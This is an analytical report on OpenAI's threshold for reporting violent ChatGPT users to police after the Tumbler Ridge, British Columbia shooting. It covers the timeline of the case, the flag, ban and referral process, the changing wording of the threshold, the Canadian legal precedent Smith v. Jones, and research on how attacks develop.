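# OpenAI's "credible and imminent risk" threshold for reporting ChatGPT users to police

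## The shooting, the banned account and OpenAI's explanation

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from the small town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, for breaking its rules on violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in the town, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. The ban became public ten days later. OpenAI said that what it had seen in June 2025 did not meet its standard for going to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of violence. Since then, families of victims have sued the company, Canadian ministers have questioned it, and OpenAI has revised the standard.

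Much of the argument depends on the differences between three steps in OpenAI's process. A flag is a signal from an automated system that a conversation or an account may break the company's rules. A ban is the closing of an account for breaking OpenAI's usage policies. A referral is a report about a user that OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative, rather than in answer to a police request for data. The standard for making a referral, called the referral threshold, is much higher than the standard for a ban. A user can therefore be flagged and then banned without the police hearing of it, as happened with Van Rootselaar.

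### June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's handling of the account in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then assessed whether the user had violated the usage policies and whether to refer the account to police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but did not refer it because it had found no sign of credible and imminent planning in what it could see at the time.

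Neither the letter nor OpenAI's statements to the press a few days earlier disclosed what Van Rootselaar had typed. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) describes the conversations only as "unspecified uses of the chatbot" that had raised alarm about possible violent intentions. The first account of their content came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, the newspaper that broke the story. Its *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police.

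OpenAI has confirmed that its automated systems flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that the company banned it and considered referring it to police but did not. The newspaper's February reporting relied on its sources for the size of the internal discussion, the split among employees and the outline of the chats. The lawsuits add details about the chats and the internal decision, but these are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

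After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public in February 2026. O'Leary wrote that she had got past the company's existing system for spotting people who come back after a ban.

### 10 February 2026

Van Rootselaar first shot and killed her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and her half-brother, Emmett Jacobs, 11, at the family home on Fellers Avenue. (News reports often call the mother Jennifer Strang. Some call Emmett a stepbrother, but his father has confirmed that he was a half-brother, according to a correction on the CBC News story by Kulkarni (2026), *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*.) She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended.

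The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, which also polices Tumbler Ridge, answered the call. According to the timeline in B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), the report of an active shooter came in at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time. Officers from the local detachment reached the school within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. Inside, they found Van Rootselaar dead, apparently by suicide. They led more than 100 students and staff out.

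Six people died at the school. B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) identifies them as Zoey Benoit, Ticaria Lampert, Abel Mwansa and Kylie Smith, all aged 12; Ezekiel Schofield, 13; and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, 39, an education assistant. Including the two people killed at the house, there were eight victims, and Van Rootselaar's death brought the toll to nine. Police initially announced one death too many because they wrongly believed that a badly wounded victim had died on the way to hospital. Chiang's September report for the Canadian Press, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), still gives the corrected toll.

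The number of injured is less certain than it appears in most reports. The Wall Street Journal reported at least 25, and other counts reach 27. The 25 seems to come from the police's first description of about 25 people at the school with *possible* injuries. The next day, B.C. RCMP reported that medical staff had examined the people police took to the local clinic and found no discernible physical injuries. Two others, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, had serious wounds and went to hospital by air ambulance. The count of 27 probably adds these two to the original 25.

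Tumbler Ridge is a town of about 2,700 people near the Alberta border, more than 1,000 kilometres from Vancouver. The Associated Press article *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) called the attack Canada's deadliest rampage since 2020, when a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people in shootings and arson attacks.

The day after the attack, the RCMP said they believed Van Rootselaar had acted alone, but American prosecutors now dispute that. In October 2026 a grand jury indicted James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, who goes by Melody, for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. Prosecutors allege that she colluded with Van Rootselaar online and helped set up an attempted livestream of the killings. Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and her trial is due to start in December, according to *Tumbler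 Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (Owen, 2026).

### How the ban became public

According to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), by 13 February a specialised team was examining Van Rootselaar's internet activity and other officers were reviewing her past contacts with the police. After learning of the shooting, OpenAI contacted the RCMP with information about her and her use of ChatGPT. This contact was not public until Friday 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal published its report.

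OpenAI confirmed the main facts the same day. It told the Associated Press that it had identified the account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect abuse, considered referring it to the RCMP, and banned it without doing so. Its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said Van Rootselaar's activity had not met that threshold because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. The news spread well beyond Canada within hours. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is timestamped 00:30 UTC on 21 February, when it was still Friday in British Columbia.

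The two adjectives appear in either order, which doesn't seem to affect the meaning. The nouns may matter more, because OpenAI stated its threshold in terms of *risk* and its finding in terms of *planning*. Someone can be dangerous without typing a plan into a chatbot. If reviewers can call a risk imminent without seeing planning, a lack of visible planning does not show that the threshold was not met. The February statement left it unclear whether they needed to see planning.

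OpenAI also told CBC News that it set the bar high because too much enforcement could distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar explanation, that the company weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress of bringing in the police unnecessarily. The worry is about false alarms, meaning referrals of people who would not have attacked anyone. A lower threshold produces more of these, but a higher one produces more missed cases, in which a user OpenAI did not refer later attacks someone. Van Rootselaar is a missed case by that definition, but this alone doesn't establish whether OpenAI made a bad decision.

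On Saturday 21 February, OpenAI repeated that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities but had judged that the account fell below the "higher threshold" for a referral. The same day, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP confirmed again, in an email quoted in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), that the company had contacted the police after the incident. According to Kulkarni, an RCMP spokesperson had also told CBC News that OpenAI had at first flagged the account only internally.

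The RCMP and OpenAI agree on when the company made contact. The RCMP's confirmation does not cover what was said in the June conversations or why OpenAI kept them to itself. The public had to rely that weekend on a short statement from OpenAI, which had a good deal at stake, and a newspaper report based largely on unnamed sources.

The newspaper also reported that Van Rootselaar's activity on other companies' services included posts about guns and a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. It said the local police already knew her from several visits to the home. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case to see whether it could improve its criteria for referrals.

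### The parties

O'Leary and the chief executive, Sam Altman, have spoken publicly for OpenAI in the dispute. Altman later apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. The RCMP investigated the shooting and was also the force OpenAI considered alerting in June 2025, so judging what a referral would have achieved partly means judging the RCMP.

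Solomon called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, four days after the disclosure, with him and his fellow Canadian federal ministers for public safety, justice and culture. Two days later, O'Leary's letter set out what the company would change.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the reports that OpenAI had held information about Van Rootselaar before the shootings "profoundly disturbing". He said the police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by social media and AI companies. When Altman apologised, Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. Since then, the province has commented on the case as a party to the lawsuit.

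Families of the victims sued before the province did. They filed seven suits in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and in September, Chiang reported, a Vancouver law firm announced 30 more on behalf of staff and current or former students of the school. OpenAI has filed dozens of separate motions asking the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

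### What is in dispute

Even if everything OpenAI said in February was accurate, its decision not to report the account to police could still have been a mistake. OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold, but the threshold could have been wrong, or the company could have misapplied it.

The threshold may have been wrong. A standard that requires imminence will miss a person who is months away from acting, however carefully reviewers apply it, and the shooting came more than seven months after the ban. If so, OpenAI's staff may have followed the rule correctly. The remedy would be a different standard, but it would lead to more referrals of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

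It is also possible that OpenAI misapplied a sound threshold. The employees who wanted to call the police read the conversations as a sign of possible real violence. If the conversations did show a credible and imminent risk, whoever overrode those employees misjudged it, and rewording the threshold would not by itself have helped. Testing this requires knowing what Van Rootselaar wrote, which OpenAI did not disclose in February.

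OpenAI's decision not to refer Van Rootselaar to police may have been reasonable given what it knew in June 2025, and may look indefensible only because of the later shooting. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Some of them write about violence as fiction, out of curiosity or in anger, and reviewers have to judge each case without knowing how it will end. To defend the decision this way, OpenAI would have to show that her conversations looked much like those of other users it had banned but not referred, and that nothing available to its reviewers set her apart.

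## How a flagged conversation could reach the police

OpenAI's blog post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) gives the fullest public description of the steps between a ChatGPT conversation and a police report. The company published it ten months after banning Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and eleven weeks after the shooting, so it may include steps that did not exist at the time of the ban. However, its outline matches the one in O'Leary's letter.

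### From detection to referral

Software first analyses what users type and upload and how they behave. OpenAI names four main kinds of tool. Classifiers are models that sort content into categories, such as threatening or harmless. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before they answer, which helps them take context into account. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Blocklists contain terms, links or other items that the company does not allow.

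Hash-matching and blocklists catch only material that someone has already catalogued, such as known images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to catch those images. A newly written conversation about violence isn't in any catalogue, so presumably the classifiers and reasoning models have to catch it. Other people can also alert the company. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) mentions reports from users and notices from outside.

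When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A novelist and a would-be attacker can type much the same sentence, and the difference may be clear only from the messages before and after it.

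The reviewers can dismiss the case, set it aside as low risk, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a more detailed review. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. OpenAI can also impose milder penalties, such as warnings. It considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before, and users can appeal.

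In a few cases, reviewers see signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm". Investigators then examine the case in more depth and assess the overall level of risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", which suggests that they work through a fixed set of factors. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the company concludes that the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. OpenAI wrote that it handles most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, directly with the user.

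### Three thresholds

A case therefore has to meet separate thresholds for a flag, a ban and a referral. The thresholds differ in how much evidence they require and in what that evidence has to show.

A conversation only has to look enough like something dangerous to be flagged. OpenAI can set this threshold fairly low because a person checks flagged conversations. A mistaken flag wastes some staff time and takes away some of the user's privacy, since a stranger reads the conversation, but the user keeps the account.

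Before OpenAI bans a user, a reviewer has to find that they broke its usage policies, which cover threats, intimidation, harassment, terrorism, violence and weapons development, among other things. The reviewer is judging something the user has already done on ChatGPT, and can see most of the evidence. OpenAI takes action, which can include a ban, when it detects someone trying to use its tools to "potentially plan or carry out violence". Because of the word "potentially", the company can close an account without deciding whether the user meant to hurt anyone. If it gets this wrong, it can restore the account on appeal.

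A referral depends on a prediction about what the user will do away from ChatGPT. To judge whether a threat is real, a reviewer would want to know whether the user owns a weapon, has a history of violence or has frightened people at school, but the chat log may contain none of this. The police or a school may have some of this information, but OpenAI normally learns it only by contacting them. A mistaken referral is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban, because restoring the account does not reverse a police visit.

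Suppose a user spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about carrying out an attack, but mentions no real place, person or date. The software flags the conversations. A reviewer easily finds a violation and bans the account, but may not know whether the user is a teenager showing off, a writer or someone who will eventually attack. Under a rule that requires a credible and imminent risk, the reviewer would not refer the case to police. OpenAI's finding in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar deserved a ban but not a referral was therefore not contradictory in itself.

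However, a threshold that depends on imminence works less well once OpenAI bans a user. If the user seems dangerous but not imminently so, OpenAI can no longer watch the account for signs that the danger is becoming imminent. It has to decide about a referral with roughly the evidence it had on the day of the ban, unless it recognises the same person on a new account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI failed to recognise her.

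### Who reviews the cases

In August 2025 OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies" but did not say how many there were. In September 2026 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the American broadcaster NPR that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, define and apply the standards for reporting cases to the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

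The plaintiffs in the September lawsuits allege a different chain of command, in which Altman and Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, approve decisions about referrals. They also allege that Lehane's team, which handles public relations and politics, overrode the investigators in Van Rootselaar's case. One complaint makes part of this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that public relations or politics play a role. The remarks Bond quotes do not identify who made the final decision.

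On either account, OpenAI makes the decision itself. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that nobody checks the companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. Marple left the team before the Van Rootselaar case, so his criticism of the arrangement is not evidence about what happened in June 2025.

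### What the public knew in June 2025

No OpenAI document published before June 2025 appears to set out when the company would report a violent user to the police, though several come close.

OpenAI's *Law Enforcement User Data Request Policy* (2024), in force from July of that year, covers what the company does when the police ask for data. It allows disclosure in an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury". The procedure begins with a request from an officer, who has to explain the emergency and why there is no time to get a court order. The policy gives no rule for a case in which only OpenAI knows about the danger.

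OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024) allowed the company to share personal data with government authorities, including information about a person's use of ChatGPT, to protect the safety of its users or the public. (Canadians came under a separate version.) The policy did not specify how serious or how close a danger had to be before OpenAI would report someone to the police. The current European policy lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among OpenAI's ways of preventing misuse, wording that the 2024 version lacks.

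The closest thing to a published referral rule came out in the same month as the ban, but it concerned biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted on 18 June, explained how the company would stop people using its models to make such weapons. OpenAI said it might suspend accounts, investigate users further and, "in egregious cases", notify the police. The post does not explain what makes a case egregious or extend the rule to guns or other violence.

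OpenAI seems to have first told the public about referrals for violence in general on 26 August 2025, about two months after it decided not to refer Van Rootselaar. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) is mostly about users in mental distress, but one paragraph covers users who plan to harm others. OpenAI routed their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where the small review team could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might refer the case to the police. People worried about privacy objected to the post.

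OpenAI's August post described this as one of its existing safeguards, which fits the company's later statement that it had considered referring Van Rootselaar in June. So OpenAI probably had an internal threshold before it published one, although the exact June wording can't be inferred from the August post. The word "may" in the post left the company free not to refer a case that met the threshold.

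### The self-harm exception

In the same paragraph, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". It gave as its reason that people's conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. ChatGPT would instead direct people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines and professional help.

OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that privacy is also a reason for caution about threats to others. But a suicidal person who confides in a chatbot puts nobody else at risk, and may stop confiding if the police turn up. Some people are a danger both to themselves and to others, as in Tumbler Ridge. Read literally, the self-harm exception would not protect someone who writes about killing other people and then themselves, because that is still a threat to others. However, a reviewer who sees only what that person writes about suicide would have no reason to call the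 police.

OpenAI soon qualified the exception for teenagers. By October 2025 it offered controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's. OpenAI said that if its systems and reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm, it might notify parents and share the information that they or "emergency responders" needed to protect the child. Parents could not otherwise see the conversations. Neither the controls nor the alerts existed in June 2025, when Van Rootselaar was 17, and even in October the alerts covered harm to the teenager but not to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began in July 2026 to alert parents when it closes a linked teenager's account over violence.

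### Requests from governments

OpenAI also gives the police information when they ask for it. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), a request has to identify the account, so the police must already have a reason to be interested in it. American authorities need a subpoena or something similar for details such as a user's name and payment records, and a warrant for the conversations themselves. A foreign force such as the RCMP can use its own country's legal process in some cases and must otherwise go through channels between governments. OpenAI normally tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

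OpenAI publishes figures on government requests for user data every six months. Non-content requests are for account details, content requests are for what users typed or received, and emergency requests are made without the usual legal process because someone's life or safety is at stake. The numbers below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* web page for the first half of 2026.

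| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Non-content and content requests both grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The table excludes American national security requests because US law allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It gave no reasons for the difference.

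These figures exclude referrals, so they don't measure how often OpenAI goes to the police unprompted. They do show that the police increasingly see ChatGPT conversations as evidence. But a request could have helped in June 2025 only if the RCMP already had grounds to look for Van Rootselaar's account. Otherwise, they depended on OpenAI to tell them.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material separately, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police, according to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It can report on this scale partly because it only has to find the material or a child in danger, not judge whether the user is about to attack someone.

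### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the "structured criteria", so outsiders do not know which factors investigators consider, how much weight each one carries or what level of risk is enough for a referral. OpenAI has a plausible reason to withhold some of this. In its June 2025 post on biology, it said it was withholding details that could help people get around its safeguards. The same worry applies to violence, because someone who knew exactly what triggered a referral could avoid typing it.

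That reason does not apply to basic statistics. To judge how strict the referral threshold is, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the software flags for violence, how many of those OpenAI bans and how many of the banned users it refers to police. OpenAI has given one number, "over 200" referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of the users or conversations behind the referrals. Two hundred referrals would cover most of the users banned for violence in that time if OpenAI banned 300, but fewer than one in a hundred if it banned 30,000.

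OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on violence prevention. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a count of referrals by country. The first report will cover July to December 2026, so unless OpenAI adds older figures, it will not show how many other people the company banned for violence in June 2025 without telling the police.

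## What "credible" and "imminent" require, and whether imminence is the right test

OpenAI has not published its structured criteria, so outsiders have to infer the referral threshold's requirements from the company's public wording, which has varied. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote of an imminent *threat*. In its press statement after the shooting, it described an imminent and credible *risk*. Six days later O'Leary (2026), writing to Solomon to explain the June 2025 decision, referred to *planning*. In April 2026 OpenAI went back to "risk" but left out the words "serious physical".

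| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Blog post by OpenAI | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| 20 February 2026 | Statement to the press | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| 26 February 2026 | Letter by O'Leary, on the June 2025 decision | "credible and imminent planning" |
| 26 February 2026 | The same letter, on the current criteria | "an imminent and credible risk" |
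| 28 April 2026 | Blog post by OpenAI | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims and their families, treats the February statement as the text of an internal policy. The statement may quote the policy, or a press officer may have been summarising a longer rule.

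"Threat" in the August post could mean either a statement that someone will do harm or a danger that they will. Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a person is moving towards violence and how to intervene, distinguish the two. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. A rule that depended on threatening statements would therefore miss most such people, so "risk" is the better word.

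The August wording also didn't include the word "credible". That probably matters less than it seems, since reviewers were unlikely to call the police about a danger they didn't think was real.

The April wording looks like shorthand for the earlier versions rather than a change of policy. Read literally, it is much broader, because "harm to others" could include fraud or harassment. But the whole post is about violence, and in the next sentence OpenAI uses the word "violence" for what it is trying to predict.

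### Planning and risk

A test of planning is narrower than a test of risk. Risk concerns what someone may do, and a reviewer can judge it from anything in the conversations, such as a plan, a growing grievance, a fascination with earlier attackers, or access to a gun. Planning is only one of these signs, and the reviewer can see it only if it appears in the conversations.

"Imminent planning" literally means planning that is about to begin, but O'Leary presumably meant planning for an attack that was about to happen. If so, reviewers needed to see both a plan and some sign that the attack would happen soon.

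The June 2025 test was probably closer to one of planning than the word "risk" in the press statement suggests. Elsewhere in her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If reviewers had already been free to refer people who left those details out, the company would have had little reason to make the change. A more generous reading is that O'Leary was describing the evidence reviewers looked for and did not find, while the threshold itself remained one of risk, but the change in criteria counts against it.

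### What each word requires

OpenAI has not publicly defined the words in its threshold. In ordinary use, and in threat assessment, they refer to quite different things.

A risk is *credible* if there is enough evidence of real intent and ability to take it seriously. Intent means the person is not joking, writing fiction or letting off steam. Ability means they could do what they describe, for example because they own a weapon and can get into the building. O'Toole (2000), then an FBI agent, used signs like these to grade threats in *The School Shooter*, a guide for schools. She rated a threat low if it was vague and implausible, medium if it had some concrete detail, such as a possible place and time, but no strong sign of preparation, and high if it was specific and plausible and the person seemed to have taken steps towards carrying it out.

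A risk can be credible without being likely. A reviewer might think that nine out of ten people who wrote a certain message would do nothing, and still take the message seriously. How much evidence to require is a policy choice, and it determines how many false alarms OpenAI accepts.

*Imminent* means expected soon, which in everyday speech suggests hours or days, though the word has no fixed limit. One reason to require imminence is that when an attack is hours away, there is no time to try something milder than calling the police, such as talking to the family. The same reason supports a looser reading, in which a danger is imminent if the person deciding will have no later chance to prevent it. For OpenAI, that moment may be the day it bans the user, because it can no longer monitor them afterward. Few people would call an attack seven months away imminent, but if OpenAI has only one chance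 to report it, the choice is much the same as if the attack were tomorrow.

OpenAI's own staff seem to have disagreed about whether the risk was imminent. According to The Next Web (2026), the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", while the company's leaders concluded that her activity fell short of the threshold. If that account is right, the word "imminent" alone did not settle the case. The plaintiffs, as Bond quotes them, allege that the investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", a phrase that does not mention timing. That allegation could be true even if OpenAI was right that the danger was not imminent.

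*Serious physical harm* refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood or timing. It plainly covers death and gunshot wounds and excludes insults and property damage.

A case can meet two of the requirements of credibility, imminence and serious harm but fail the third. A user who is about to shove a colleague poses a credible and imminent risk, but not of serious harm. A child who writes that he will bomb his school from a fighter jet tonight describes serious and imminent harm, but the threat is not credible. A user who is making serious preparations for a killing a year from now poses a credible risk of serious harm, but not an imminent one.

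### Four invented cases

The table applies the three requirements to four invented users, taking "imminent" in its everyday sense.

| Case | Credible? | Imminent? | Serious physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist drafts a scene in which a character attacks a railway station | No | No | Only in the story |
| A man who has just lost his job writes that he wishes his former colleagues were dead | Not on this evidence | No | Yes, if he means it |
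| A gun owner sets out a detailed attack on a real workplace but gives no date | Yes | No | Yes |
| A user names a former partner, has a weapon and writes that he is going to kill her tonight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The novelist's chats may contain more planning than any of the others, because thriller plots involve so much of it. A reviewer can dismiss the case only by judging credibility. Signs that the fiction was a cover might include using a real address where an invented one would do, or asking how to buy a weapon rather than how to describe one. These signs could help a reviewer judge intent and ability without knowing when an attack might happen.

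The angry man may have forgotten his message by morning, or he may go on to send dozens like it. OpenAI acknowledged in April that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. A message that means little by itself could therefore become part of a credible case a month later, but only if OpenAI has left the account open and someone looks at the message again.

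The named target is the easiest case, yet a strict test of planning could miss it, because someone acting in a rage may have no plan beyond getting in the car. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI would have declined to report such a person for lack of a plan, which suggests that planning was something reviewers usually looked for and not an absolute condition. An imminence test also depends on speed, since software has to flag the message, a person has to read it and the company has to reach the right police force, all before the attack. In her letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police to speed up reporting.

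The dispute over imminence is mostly about people like the remaining user, the gun owner with a detailed plan and no date. Under the February wording, taken in its everyday sense, OpenAI would ban this user and tell nobody. It would do the same under O'Leary's planning wording, because the planning is credible but not imminent.

### Smith v. Jones

In *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually cited as *Smith v. Jones*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered when a danger to the public overrides solicitor-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer secret. The case, in which both names are pseudonyms, involved a man who had a plan but no date for carrying it out.

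Jones was charged with aggravated sexual assault on a sex worker in Vancouver. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, Dr Smith, to help prepare the defence, and told him that whatever he said to Smith was privileged. *Secrets and Lives*, by the law professor Renke, describes what followed. In a ninety-minute interview in July 1997, Jones described in detail how he had prepared to kill the woman, and said he had planned to kill others after her. Smith told the lawyer the next day that without treatment Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies. In November, Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not hear any of this, and asked a court to let him disclose it.

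All nine judges of the Supreme Court agreed that Smith could warn the authorities, but they split six to three on how much he could reveal. The minority would have let him disclose his opinion of Jones but not Jones's confession. The majority held that privilege gives way when an identifiable person or group faces "an imminent risk of serious bodily harm or death". The majority told judges to consider the clarity, seriousness and imminence of the danger, and to weigh each factor according to the case.

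Clarity covers much of what OpenAI calls credibility. Justice Cory, who wrote for the majority, suggested looking for long-range planning, a method, a history of violence and an identifiable victim or group. Jones had not chosen a particular next victim, but a group was enough. The pupils and staff of a named school would presumably also be enough.

Seriousness requires a danger of death or serious bodily harm, which can include serious psychological harm. A planned nonviolent crime does not qualify, even if it is certain to happen.

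Cory wrote that an imminent threat must create a sense of urgency, even if the harm would come later. His example was a prisoner who vows to kill someone when he is released in three years. If the prisoner made the threat with enough intensity and detail to convince a reasonable bystander, a court could treat it as imminent. A remark made in a passing fit of anger would usually not be enough.

The Court read "imminent" very broadly. Jones had set no date. Almost four months passed between the interview and Smith's application, and another sixteen before the Supreme Court ruled. According to Renke, Jones was in custody by then, having surrendered as a condition of his appeal. The majority still found the danger imminent, partly because Jones, while on bail, had admitted to visiting the neighbourhood a court had told him to avoid.

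By Cory's standard, the gun owner with no date could well pose an imminent danger, because the detail of the plan makes up for the missing date, but the man who wished his colleagues dead would not. OpenAI's wording, "imminent and credible", reads more like a checklist on which a case has to pass every item. A missing date can then decide the case, whereas under Cory's approach it is one weakness to weigh against the other evidence. Courts can also slip into treating *Smith v. Jones* as a checklist. Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?* quotes an Ontario judge who in 2020 restated the test as three separate questions, the last of which was simply whether the danger was imminent.

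The comparison with OpenAI has limits. Smith was an experienced forensic psychiatrist who had questioned Jones face to face, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from someone they cannot question. The Court also allowed Smith to disclose but did not require him to. The first judge had ordered disclosure, but the Court of Appeal thought this went beyond the judge's powers. Renke considered the judgment correct in principle but so badly explained that it was "more likely to vex than help" people facing hard decisions about disclosure.

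It still carries some weight as an argument about confidentiality in general. Solicitor-client privilege is the strongest protection of secrets that Canadian courts recognise. In a passage that appears in Alexi's *What is the legal test for establishing litigation privilege?*, the Court reasoned that an exception to it must also apply to every lesser duty of confidentiality. If a man's conversations in preparing his own defence can lose their protection over a danger with no date, it is hard to see why conversations with a chatbot should have more. (Whether Canadian law requires a company to go to the police is a separate matter.)

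### The objection to imminence

Someone who objects to the imminence requirement doesn't have to believe that Van Rootselaar was about to attack in June 2025. The argument goes like this:

1. People who carry out planned attacks usually develop them over weeks or months.
2. During that time they often reveal that they mean to do harm, without stating the target, means and timing.
3. Other people can intervene most easily in that period, before the attacker is ready.
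4. So a threshold that requires imminence prevents a referral at the time when it would do the most good.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. The research supports the first two fairly well, with some qualifications, and the third less directly.

### How long attacks take to develop

The best-known evidence comes from a US Secret Service study of school attacks. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002) examined 37 attacks by 41 current or recent students at American schools between 1974 and 2000. Almost all the attackers had formed the idea of doing harm before the day of the attack, some only a day or two earlier and others as long as a year before.

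An FBI study of mostly adult attackers found a similar spread. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who had carried out shootings between 2000 and 2013. Of the 34 whose planning time it could establish, 77% had planned for a week or longer.

"Weeks" therefore fairly describes most planned attacks, while "months" fits a smaller number. A minority leave only days, and dropping the imminence requirement would gain little time in those cases. The Secret Service also chose its cases partly because the attackers had selected the school or a victim in advance, so its sample is bound to contain a lot of planning and leaves out fights that escalated.

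Defenders of imminence can accept all of this and point to everyone else who has violent thoughts for weeks or months. For *Homicidal Fantasies*, Kenrick and Sheets (1993) asked American university students whether they had ever imagined killing someone. About 73% of the men and 66% of the women said that they had. Explicit threats are usually less serious than they sound, too. Cornell, Sheras and colleagues (2004), in *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, followed 188 threats that 35 Virginia schools assessed using the team's method. The schools resolved 70% of them quickly as "transient", meaning that the student had been joking, say, or angry for a moment. (The students knew that adults had taken notice, so this study can't show what all of them would have done if nobody had.)

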